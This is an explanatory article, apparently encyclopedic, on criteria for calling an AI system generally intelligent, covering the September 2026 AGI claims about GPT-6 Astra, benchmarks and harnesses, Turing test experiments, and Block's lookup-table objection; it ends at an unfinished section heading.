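# Criteria for Agreeing That an AI System Is Generally Intelligent

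## What a criterion for general intelligence has to settle

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system whose abilities are general rather than confined to a few tasks. Unlike a chess program, which can only play chess, a generally intelligent system would cope with most of what a person might bring to it, including problems its builders did not foresee. Several leading AI companies name AGI as their goal. Researchers have proposed many criteria, or conditions that a system must meet to count as generally intelligent, but none is generally accepted. This lack of agreement became hard to ignore in September 2026, when two prominent company leaders spoke of AGI as already existing.

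### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", as Axios (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said he expected the previous model, Astra or the next one to cross "most people's AGI threshold". Three days after the release, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived."

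Huang had a stake in the answer, because Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and sold it the chips for training Astra, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. An incentive does not make a claim false. The more serious problem was that nobody could check Huang's claim, because he had not said what he meant by AGI. Accounts of Brockman's position differ. The Next Web attributed to him one of OpenAI's formulas, systems "generally smarter than humans", while the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or an evidentiary threshold. The formula would not have helped much, since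 it comes with no way of measuring "generally smarter".

The AGI Society is a research body with its own conference and journal. Because the two claims came without a standard, it gathered the standards that researchers had proposed over the decades and compared Astra's published results with them. The collection starts with Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person. It also includes psychometric tests, an employment test, a coffee-making test for robots, several recent benchmarks, and standards involving video games, driverless cars and automated laboratory science. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage contributed a list of ten very different tasks and counted success on eight as strong evidence of generality.

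Astra did well on some tests in this collection, but nobody had tested it directly on other proposed dimensions of general intelligence. The AGI Society cited OpenAI's figures of 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which covers the use of ordinary computer software. The society had only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to originate something that its designers cannot explain through its design. It also concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists, and that none existed before the current generation of models either.

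### Where the term comes from

The term AGI has had a loose meaning since its origins, which Kahn (2026) traces in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, used the term in a little-noticed 1997 paper for a conference on nanotechnology. He meant systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that reason with general knowledge, and that could replace a human mind in essentially any operation that would otherwise need one.

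A few years later, a group of researchers around Ben Goertzel needed a title for a book on machines that could tackle a wide range of problems. Most machine learning programs of the time handled one task each, and the group wanted a name that marked the difference. Goertzel considered "real AI" and "strong AI". According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), Shane Legg suggested "artificial general intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper, and the group settled on it in 2002. Around 2005, Gubrud pointed out in one of the community's online discussions that he had used the term first.

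In the book, Goertzel described AGI systems as having "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", and as able to solve varied complex problems and learn to solve new ones. Kahn objects that this leaves open what degree is reasonable and which problems count. But a loose definition was enough for the group's purpose, which was to distinguish their research programme from neighbouring ones at a time when, as Goertzel recalls in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, anyone who talked of building thinking machines risked being taken for "a nutcase".

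It works less well as a commercial milestone. Legg put AGI on the front page of DeepMind's first business plan when he co-founded the company in 2010, and OpenAI made it part of its mission in 2015. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, a declaration of AGI by OpenAI's board would have cut off Microsoft's rights to later technology. Huxiu reports that the two companies replaced that trigger with fixed dates in April 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has since called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026).

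### Definition, criterion, test and threshold

Arguments about AGI often conflate definitions, criteria, tests and thresholds. A definition gives the meaning of the term. A criterion turns that meaning into a condition that a system either meets or fails. A test is the procedure, including tasks and scoring, for checking whether a system meets the criterion. A threshold is the score at which the tester counts the criterion as met.

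*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by a team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, supplies all four. Its definition of AGI is an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The criterion is to match such an adult across ten areas of cognition, the test is a set of cognitive batteries like those psychologists give to people, and the threshold is a combined score of 100%. A critic can reject any one of these and keep the rest, for example by accepting the definition but doubting that test batteries designed for people measure the same abilities in a machine.

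Other proposals deliberately leave out one of the pieces. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill that a human can, with the same efficiency. Its latest test, ARC-AGI-3, covers part of that ability. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation expects a future AGI to be able to solve the benchmark but repeats that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. Success on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore a necessary condition for AGI but not a sufficient one.

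An exact threshold doesn't help if few people accept the definition behind it. In March 2026, six months before Astra, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Huang when an AI would be able to start a technology company and grow it to a $1 billion valuation. Huang answered that AGI in this sense already existed, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. One could check such a claim against a valuation, but building a business draws on only some human abilities, and Kahn notes that few AI researchers would define AGI this way.

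Whether a system counts as generally intelligent can depend entirely on the definition used. The consultancy Forrester judged Astra by a definition it had published 13 months earlier and announced the result in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra matched all human cognitive capabilities, and that he expected to find trivial things an eight-year-old can do that Astra cannot. Forrester and Walsh could still agree on every fact about the model, because Forrester was describing the first of four stages of AGI, while Walsh was asking for the whole human range.

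### Breadth and level

Much of the difference between Forrester's and Walsh's positions comes from two separate quantities, breadth and level. Breadth is the range of tasks a system can handle. Level is how well it does a task, usually compared with people. Musser illustrates the difference with the pocket calculator, which is superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models, which were general but barely articulate. For this reason, Google DeepMind's 2023 framework, *Levels of AGI*, grades systems on breadth and level separately.

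A criterion for general intelligence has to set both the breadth of tasks a system must handle and the level at which it must perform them. If it requires great breadth but only a low level, the early language models already qualify, which is roughly the position of Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. No human would qualify if the criterion required matching the best expert in every field. Present systems perform much better on some tasks than on others, and a single average can hide a serious weakness, so a criterion also needs a rule for whether strength in one area may make up for weakness in another.

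Very high ability in every area is better described as superintelligence, which Kahn explains as an AI smarter than all humans combined. The early AGI researchers expected machines to reach superintelligence eventually and saw nothing special about human-level intelligence, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point". Agüera y Arcas complains in Musser's article that many people who now speak of AGI mean superintelligence or machine consciousness. People who use the term this way will reject a claim of AGI because the system is not superintelligent or conscious, even if the speaker never meant to say it was.

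Consciousness, the capacity for felt experience, is separate from ability. An animal that can't do arithmetic may well feel pain, and a calculator presumably feels nothing. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes consciousness, AGI and superintelligence with the example of a conscious machine that has the intelligence of an unremarkable person, which would be AGI but not a superintelligence. Performance tests alone do not establish whether a system is conscious.

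### Models, agents, benchmarks and harnesses

The systems now in dispute are mostly large language models. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Developers train it by having it predict the next word in a huge amount of text and adjusting the values when it is wrong. Predicting text well requires both grammar and considerable knowledge of the world, so the resulting model can do many things nobody specifically trained it to do. Developers then usually train it further, for example by rewarding successful answers.

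An AI agent is a model that can take actions as well as answer questions. Given a goal, it takes a step, such as clicking a button or running a program, then uses the result to choose the next step. It repeats this until it judges the job finished. According to Axios, OpenAI's launch video for Astra shows the model formatting a legal contract and building a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

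Researchers compare systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark often includes a human baseline, the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. For example, ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar games without instructions, and ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them before testing any claims about machines. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once the best systems score near the maximum, because it no longer separates one system from another.

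Testing a model requires a harness, the software that presents the tasks and passes on the answers. It determines what the model sees, what it remembers and which tools it can use. ARC Prize ran Astra in two harnesses. In the standard one, the model could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The other used OpenAI features designed to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other.

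### Tasks, people, learning and the system under test

Legg recently described AGI as an agent that can do "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do". Kahn asks which things and which people. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked similar questions about OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", and also asked what the test conditions would be and what tools would be available.

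The choice of tasks is partly a choice of values. Johnson objects in Information Age that the phrase "economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter favours whatever labour markets reward and leaves out care and ethical judgement, among other things. A criterion must also settle whether physical tasks count. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* cites the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke, have a fight". A language model without a robot cannot grease a car. Whether that should count against it depends on whether general intelligence means intellectual range or the ability to get by in the physical world.

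The choice of people to compare the system with matters just as much. Proposals have used the average adult, the well-educated adult and the leading expert in each field. These give very different thresholds, so the same model can be above one and far below another.

Perhaps the deepest disagreement is over whether it matters how a system acquired its skill. Two systems may get the same score even though one has practised on thousands of similar problems and the other has never seen anything like them. Someone who cares only about the work done would consider them equal. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, holds in Musser's article that a truly intelligent system should not need to consume the entire internet, and should learn better than people do from much less reading. A related dispute concerns what counts as learning after release. The interviewer at Stratechery suggested that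 AGI might require a model that learns continuously, whereas present agents rely on writing notes to themselves. Brockman cared whether the system adapts to its user, and regarded it as a detail whether it does so through changes to the network or through a scratchpad.

Finally, anyone claiming that a system is generally intelligent has to specify the system, including its harness and tools as well as the model. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society therefore treated the result as evidence of what OpenAI was developing, and did not count the discovery among Astra's own abilities.

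## Passing for human: the Turing test and its results

The oldest well-known criterion for machine intelligence is the ability to pass for human in conversation. Alan Turing, a British mathematician and a founder of computer science, proposed it in 1950 as the imitation game, now called the Turing test. For decades no program passed convincingly. Since 2025, researchers have reported clear passes by some language models and a clear failure by another, in tests whose designs differ in several ways.

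### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" To answer it, he would have needed definitions of "machine" and "think". If those definitions followed ordinary usage, answering the question would take something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. So he replaced it with a closely related question about a game.

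Three people play the imitation game: a man, a woman and an interrogator, or judge, who sits in a separate room. The judge knows the other two only as X and Y and asks them questions, which they answer in writing. The man tries to mislead the judge about who is who, while the woman tries to help. At the end the judge says which is the man. Turing then asked whether, if a machine took the man's part, the judge would "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between a man and a woman. He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with this comparison of error rates.

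The judge saw only written answers, so looks and voices didn't count, but the questions could cover almost any subject. In Turing's sample exchange, the judge asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge (the witness declines), a chess move, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. After about 30 seconds the witness answers 105621, which is 100 too low. Perfect arithmetic would reveal that the witness was a machine, so passing depends partly on hiding what machines do better than people.

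Turing conceded that his test might be weighted too heavily against the machine, which might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. Failing the test would therefore prove little. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a 2004 edition of Turing's paper, concludes from this passage that Turing was offering a criterion for thinking, not a definition of it. On Copeland's reading, passing the test is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary.

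Turing also predicted in the paper that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits would play the game so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Later testers often used these figures as a pass mark, but Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who are you?* that the numbers are part of a prediction about machines around the year 2000, not part of the criterion. Turing's later remarks support this reading. In 1952 he expected it to take "at least 100 years" for a machine to pass (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025, *The Imitation Game According To Turing*).

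### What Turing left open

Turing's wording leaves some doubt about whom the machine should imitate. In his opening description it replaces a man who is pretending to be a woman, so some commentators think the machine must also pretend to be a woman. But a later passage has a man play B, the other contestant, and in 1952 Turing said that the machine has to pretend to be a man. Copeland thinks it unlikely that Turing wanted a machine to impersonate a woman. In his view, the man–woman game is there to supply the error rate that the machine has to match. Most later experimenters have left that game out.

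Turing did not fix the length of the game either, since the five minutes appear only in his forecast. The forecast describes the judge only as an "average interrogator", and in 1952 he added that judges should not be experts on machines. That year he also described a two-party version, in which a jury questions a single witness and decides whether it is a person or a computer.

These gaps gave organisers of public contests a lot of freedom. Hugh Loebner founded the annual Loebner Prize competition in 1991. In its early years, judges spoke to one witness at a time, kept to a single topic the witness had chosen, and ranked the witnesses by how human they seemed. The organisers moved to the three-party format in 2004 and held the last contest in 2019. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who chaired the prize committee, called the contest a "truncated, dumbed down version" of Turing's test in his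 foreword to Epstein's *Parsing the Turing Test* (2008).

### What counts as passing

Researchers have scored the test in several ways, so a machine can pass under one rule and fail under another. Under Turing's own rule, a machine passes if judges correctly identify it no more often than they correctly identify the man in the man–woman game.

A simpler rule replaces *r* with 50%, the accuracy of a judge who guesses. In a three-party test, the judge decides which of two participants is human, so at 50% judges choose the machine as often as the real person.

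Under the most lenient rule, which is based on the 70% figure in Turing's forecast, a machine passes if it fools judges in 30% of games. In 2014 the University of Reading used this rule to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Temtsin and colleagues regard the rule as a misreading of Turing. They add that the chatbot posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which may have made judges more tolerant of its limited conversation.

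Two-party tests need to measure how often judges accept real people as human, because judges may tend to call everyone human or everyone a machine. In an earlier two-party experiment, which Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, the most successful version of GPT-4 passed for human in 49.7% of games. This was just short of the 50% rule, but well below the 66% rate for real people.

Small samples are a further problem, because many researchers declare a pass when judges' accuracy is "not significantly different from chance", which is easy to achieve with few judges. Wellyanto and colleagues built a system to imitate a member of their own team, using ten years of that person's messages. Friends and colleagues then chatted with the system and the person it imitated for up to ten minutes. They identified the real person in 13 of 20 rounds, or 65%. Guessing would produce a result at least that far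 from 50% about a quarter of the time, so the difference from chance is not significant. Wellyanto and colleagues treat the figure as only suggestive. A convincing pass needs many more rounds and some evidence that the judges could detect a poor imitation.

### Jones and Bergen's experiments

The best-known pass, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), meets both conditions. The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, though Jones and Bergen had first circulated the results in 2025. They ran five-minute games with two groups: 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 workers from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant played eight rounds, four as judge and four as human witness.

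The judge chatted with a person and a machine side by side. When time ran out, or earlier if the judge was ready, the judge said which one was human and why. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

They tested GPT-4.5 from OpenAI and LLaMa-3.1-405B from Meta, both advanced language models at the time. For comparison, they included the older GPT-4o and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules. ELIZA was a check on the judges, because if they could not tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot the better models would not be evidence that those models seemed human.

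In their basic instructions, Jones and Bergen told each language model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the judge that it was human. They also supplied the rules of the game, recent news and details that participants would share, such as the psychology courses on offer. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and LLaMa the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They had chosen this persona after trying five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which judges picked the machine as the human.

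| System | Persona? | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 scored significantly above 50% in both groups, meaning that judges took it for the human more often than they took the actual human. LLaMa's overall score of 56% was not significantly different from chance, although it beat the human witnesses when the judges were Prolific workers. Undergraduates were harder to fool than Prolific workers, whatever the system, and Jones and Bergen suggest that this is because undergraduates could draw on common ground, such as campus slang and places to eat lunch.

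Without the persona, neither model passed reliably. Undergraduates identified both at rates well above chance, and GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA in either group. The persona also makes models harder to compare. GPT-4.5 scored 73% with it, but GPT-4o, which scored 21%, never received it. With only the basic instructions, GPT-4.5 scored 36%, which would still count as a pass under the lenient 70% rule.

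Jones and Bergen think a pass counts even if it depends on a character that the researchers wrote, because every AI system needs some instruction, and a model without any would admit to being an AI. They still find the dependence informative. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen suggests that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so.

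The judges relied mainly on small talk, which occurred in 61% of games. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, and in 19% they asked directly whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind that Turing had imagined. When judges explained their verdicts, they most often cited the witness's writing style. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for making a model abandon its instructions, but few did. They also did well when they chose a witness as the human because it did *not* know something. Some who picked ELIZA as the human thought it too rude or sarcastic to be an AI.

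Five minutes is short, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with 205 Prolific workers and games that lasted exactly 15 minutes. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5, so they used GPT-5 instead. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. Both language models passed even though the conversations were nearly three times as long as before, with a median of 22 messages.

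### A stricter test with the opposite result

Temtsin and colleagues, most of them at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, got the opposite result with GPT-4-Turbo, an earlier OpenAI model. They objected that nobody had followed Turing's instructions faithfully. Unlike most experimenters, they set no time limit and also ran the man–woman game, to obtain the error rate against which Turing wanted to score the machine.

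After exclusions, 37 games of each kind remained. Participants sat in separate rooms, and the judge used two laptops, one for each witness. Following Turing's remark about experts, the researchers kept people from the computer science and philosophy departments out of the machine game. They also turned away participants who knew each other. Judges asked questions until they were ready to decide, then stuck a note on each laptop saying "human" or "computer".

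In the machine game, 36 of the 37 judges (97%) correctly identified GPT-4-Turbo. In the man–woman game, only 16 of 37 (43%) correctly told the man from the woman. GPT-4-Turbo therefore failed by a wide margin under Turing's rule. Judges also took less time to identify it, averaging 14 minutes, compared with 24 in the man–woman game.

The choice of scoring rule cannot explain why this outcome differs from Jones and Bergen's. The 43% in the man–woman game was not significantly different from 50%, so Turing's rule and the chance rule set much the same threshold. A machine that judges identify 97% of the time fails under every rule in use, while GPT-4.5 with its persona, which judges identified only 27% of the time, would pass under all of them.

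Temtsin and colleagues argue that a five-minute limit discourages judges from probing further, but the evidence for this is weak. Game length did not predict whether their own judges answered correctly, and the models in Jones and Bergen's replication passed at 15 minutes, about the average length of the New Zealand machine games.

The model and its instructions are more likely explanations. Jones and Bergen's judges also caught GPT-4o, a later model than GPT-4-Turbo, in 79% of games when it had no persona. The New Zealand prompt did describe a character, a student at the University of Canterbury, but it asked for "formal language" with frequent grammatical mistakes, in answers of up to two sentences. That is an odd combination, and Jones and Bergen's judges paid more attention to style than to anything else. Jones and Bergen's persona used slang, and their prompt also included news and local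 details that a real participant would know. Neither team tested the other's combination of model and prompt, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference. But the prompt alone can have a large effect, as GPT-4.5's score rose from 36% without the persona to 73% with it.

### How much depends on the judge

A pass shows that particular judges could not tell the AI from a person, but a difference may still exist. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separated judges' failure to detect a difference from the absence of one, using more than 3,800 human judges. The judges read a short story about deception, irony or misunderstanding and two written answers to a question about it, one from a person and one from a GPT model. They had to pick out the human's answer or the AI's without holding a conversation with either.

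Zhao and colleagues measured how well judges told AI answers from human ones on a scale where 0 means guessing. With answers from GPT-4, people scored 1.36 when looking for the AI's answer and 1.10 when looking for the human's. With GPT-5, these scores fell to 0.77 and 0.27, still better than guessing. GPT-5 scored above 2 on both tasks when it judged its own answers and people's. A simple statistical model could separate GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, using features such as punctuation and typing errors that people made little use of.

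Judges may become harder to fool as they meet more AI impostors. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (2026), middle-school students played a group game over two days and voted on which player was an AI. The odds of a correct vote were about one and a half times as high on the second day, though the analysis rests on only 215 votes. Jones and Bergen gave their judges no feedback between rounds, and they list practice with feedback, expert judges and games of an hour or more as conditions still to test.

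### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet and other hard versions

A bet from 2002 sets a much harder test. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and the proceeds go to a charity of the winner's choice. In *Why I Think I Will Win* (2002), Kapor argued that a computer would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person.

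The rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) call for three judges and four candidates: one computer and three people the judges do not know. Each judge interviews each candidate by text for two hours, for a total of 24 hours. The candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human or machine, and ranks all four from least to most human.

To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human, and its median rank for humanness must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three people. A committee with one member for each side and one neutral member appoints the judges, who may be experts but need not be. The committee also decides the detailed procedure. Each session must include at least three trials, but the published rules do not specify how many the computer has to pass.

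Kurzweil did not claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had won him his bet in 2014, though that would have suited him. He found the chatbot lacking and expected a long period of dubious claims before a real pass. Jones and Bergen's results do not settle the bet either, because their longest games lasted 15 minutes, which the judge split between two witnesses.

As of early December 2026, no published Turing test of a 2026 model appears to have used expert judges or hours of conversation. *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) describes the closest to a long test, a Finnish experiment from May 2026. It tested ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish with no time limit, and games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Segersven and Henttonen expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training and because everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the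 formal language.

The model passed, with 17 of 36 judges choosing correctly at the end, 16 choosing wrongly and 3 undecided. Many judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but in the 23 assessments where they relied on it, they were right in 2 and wrong in 15. The model had written its own persona after the researchers described the experiment and asked it to suggest a prompt. This partly answers Bergen's doubt about whether models can work out what they need to do to appear human.

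But the Finnish games were not long conversations by the bet's standard. Participants acted as judge and witness at the same time, and judges asked an average of about five questions per game. The software also gave the model the length of the human's answer so that its own would match. With only 33 definite verdicts, the data are still compatible with a true accuracy of 65%.

All of these results come from text conversations. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a spoken version of the test with nine systems that take in and produce speech. They collected 2,968 judgments of dialogues between these systems and 28 people, and none of the systems passed.

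## What passing a Turing test does and does not show

Some language models now pass for human in short text conversations. Concluding from this that they are generally intelligent requires a further argument connecting conversation with intelligence. Critics of that argument have described both an unintelligent machine that would pass the test and intelligent beings that would fail it.

### The argument that passing is enough

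The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Open conversation can probe any subject, because the judge may ask about anything.
2. Only a generally intelligent system could keep giving human-like answers to unrestricted probing.
3. Therefore, a system that passes an unrestricted Turing test is generally intelligent.

In Turing's sample exchange, the judge moves from poetry to arithmetic to chess within a few lines. The next question would expose a program that could do only one of these things. Daniel Dennett, who later chaired the Loebner Prize committee, wrote in 1985 that the test as Turing conceived it was "plenty strong enough as a test of thinking", and defied anyone to improve on it. In *Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett compares the test to the net on a basketball hoop, which removes any doubt about whether the ball went through.

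In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), the Harvard computer scientist Stuart Shieber uses two comparisons to explain why philosophers disagree about the test. Opponents compare intelligence to a bad cold, which has a hidden cause, so a child who wants a day off school can fake the symptoms. Defenders compare it to fluency in Italian, which nobody could fake through an hour of chatting in perfect Italian, because talking that way is being fluent.

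### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known objection to the argument in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He describes a machine that could handle unrestricted questioning but, he argues, would have no intelligence at all.

Block first makes the test stronger by removing the human judge, since simple tricks can fool people. The chatbot ELIZA, for example, looks for keywords and returns a stock reply to the highest-ranked one. If someone types "My father is afraid of everybody", it may ask what else comes to mind about the father. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room while she was talking to it. Block thinks it would be silly to let the gullibility of the judges decide whether a machine thinks. He therefore supposes that someone has defined a sensible reply, and makes the criterion the capacity to keep replying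 sensibly, whatever the other party says.

Block's machine meets this criterion by looking up its replies. A large team of programmers lists every conversation two people could type in an hour in which one side makes sense throughout. To keep that side consistent, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences and types the fourth sentence from one of them. It continues until the hour is over.

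The machine always has a sensible answer, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster" because its programmers thought of every joke and argument beforehand. He compares it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and seems brilliant until someone notices that he is copying each one's moves against the other.

Block uses "intelligence" to mean the possession of thought or reason, which is not quite what people dispute when they argue about AGI. If general intelligence depended only on the range of questions a system can answer, his machine would do extremely well for an hour. But it would fail completely if general intelligence includes coping with problems its builders did not foresee, because they had to foresee everything.

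### The reply from size

Nobody could build Block's machine, because the table would be too big. Suppose a conversation can continue sensibly in ten ways at each word. There are then 10 possible first words, 100 possible two-word openings, and so on, so a table for 500-word conversations needs about 10⁵⁰⁰ entries. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Even if each atom could store a whole entry, a table for 80-word conversations would use them all.

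The programmers could save space by storing only one reply to each thing the judge might say, so that the number of entries depends only on the judge's words. If the judge supplies half of the 500 words, the table still needs 10²⁵⁰ entries. Block's estimate for an hour of conversation is far higher. He starts from an old estimate of 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of 20 words and assumes that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure he admits is arbitrary. A conversation of 100 such sentences then has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible versions.

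Shieber uses the size of the table to calculate the longest test that a memorising machine could pass. He assumes that a memory could store one bit, a single yes-or-no value, in the smallest volume that physics allows, and that the memory fills the entire accessible universe. Such a memory would hold fewer than 10²⁰⁰ bits. The table grows exponentially with the length of the conversation, so it would fill even this memory after about 670 characters, or 140 words, which take less than a minute to say at normal speaking speed. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber later took account of the time that signals need to cross the memory. He calculated that the longest test the machine could pass would last about 27 seconds, or 18 seconds under a stricter physical limit on storage.

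Block anticipated the complaint about size and answered that his machine only has to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. If intelligence were simply the capacity for sensible conversation, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, and Block's description contains none. This seems right as an objection to a definition. But if Turing was offering a criterion, as Copeland holds, it only has to work in the actual world, where no such table can exist. Dennett complained that philosophers had used Turing's proposal as a pretext for "interminable arguing about imaginary counterexamples".

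The computer scientist Drew McDermott thinks the table might be intelligent if it did exist. In *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013), he supposes that cognitive scientists have written a program that models a human mind. Another program could then work out the model's answer to every possible remark and store the results, without any person inventing a reply. McDermott considers the table an optimised version of the original program, so anyone who would call the model intelligent should hesitate to deny that the table is. A defender of Block could respond that the model did all the thinking beforehand and that the table only returns the stored answers.

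The size of the table needed rules out complete memorisation, but a machine could still pass in other ways without general intelligence. Block suggests one that combines a much smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. It would not have to be perfect, since real people misread questions, get bored and ramble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also points out that ruling out the table does not rule out every other mere simulation of intelligence. Shieber accepts this limit and claims only to have defeated Block's argument, without proving that passing the test is enough to show intelligence.

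Today's language models run in data centres and are far too small to store an answer to every possible conversation, so they must be able to work out replies to remarks that never appeared in their training data. That counts against the idea that they merely look up their answers, but it doesn't settle how widely their methods apply or how well they would work on tasks very different from conversation.

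### What judges probe in practice

Even if only a generally intelligent system could survive unrestricted probing, a pass is informative only if the judges actually probe. Shieber shows that, under ideal conditions, a limited number of tests could give overwhelming evidence of a general capacity. If a system can handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, and a tester draws *k* conversations at random from all possible ones, the probability that the system responds sensibly in more than 75% of the sample is less than e^(−*k*/16). This is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000.

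Human judges do not choose their questions at random from everything a person could say. Most of Jones and Bergen's judges made small talk, and few asked about knowledge or reasoning. A thousand such conversations would be strong evidence that a system can make small talk, but Shieber's calculation would not apply to its ability in mathematics or law. Shieber sees a similar problem in rehearsed demonstrations, where the questioner keeps to topics that the program handles well. The transcript contains no information about the program's general abilities, though it may look impressive.

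A judge in a Turing test may raise any subject, but in the five-minute tests that researchers have run, the judge must divide the time between two witnesses and can ask only a few questions. A more demanding judge with several hours could teach both witnesses an invented card game and play it with them, or ask for a long proof and then change one of its assumptions. Even then, the judge could not test some abilities, such as changing a bicycle tyre, because the judge can ask how it is done but can't watch the witness do it.

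Whether a system was designed to pass the test also matters. *The flawed Turing test*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical AI designed to track rats across a city. If this system unexpectedly passed a Turing test, that would be impressive because it was not designed to do so. A program built specifically to pass would deserve less credit, just as an exam reveals less about students who have studied only the topics on it. GPT-4.5 falls somewhere between these cases. OpenAI built it for general use, but Jones and Bergen chose its winning persona after trying several prompts.

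The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recommends treating a pass as evidence that makes intelligence more probable. The evidence is stronger when the sessions are long, the judges are skilled and the test is repeated many times with different people. On this view, the passes reported since 2025 are good evidence that some models can imitate people in short, casual conversations. They are much weaker evidence of broad ability, because the judges tested only a small range of abilities.

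### Whether a generally intelligent system has to pass

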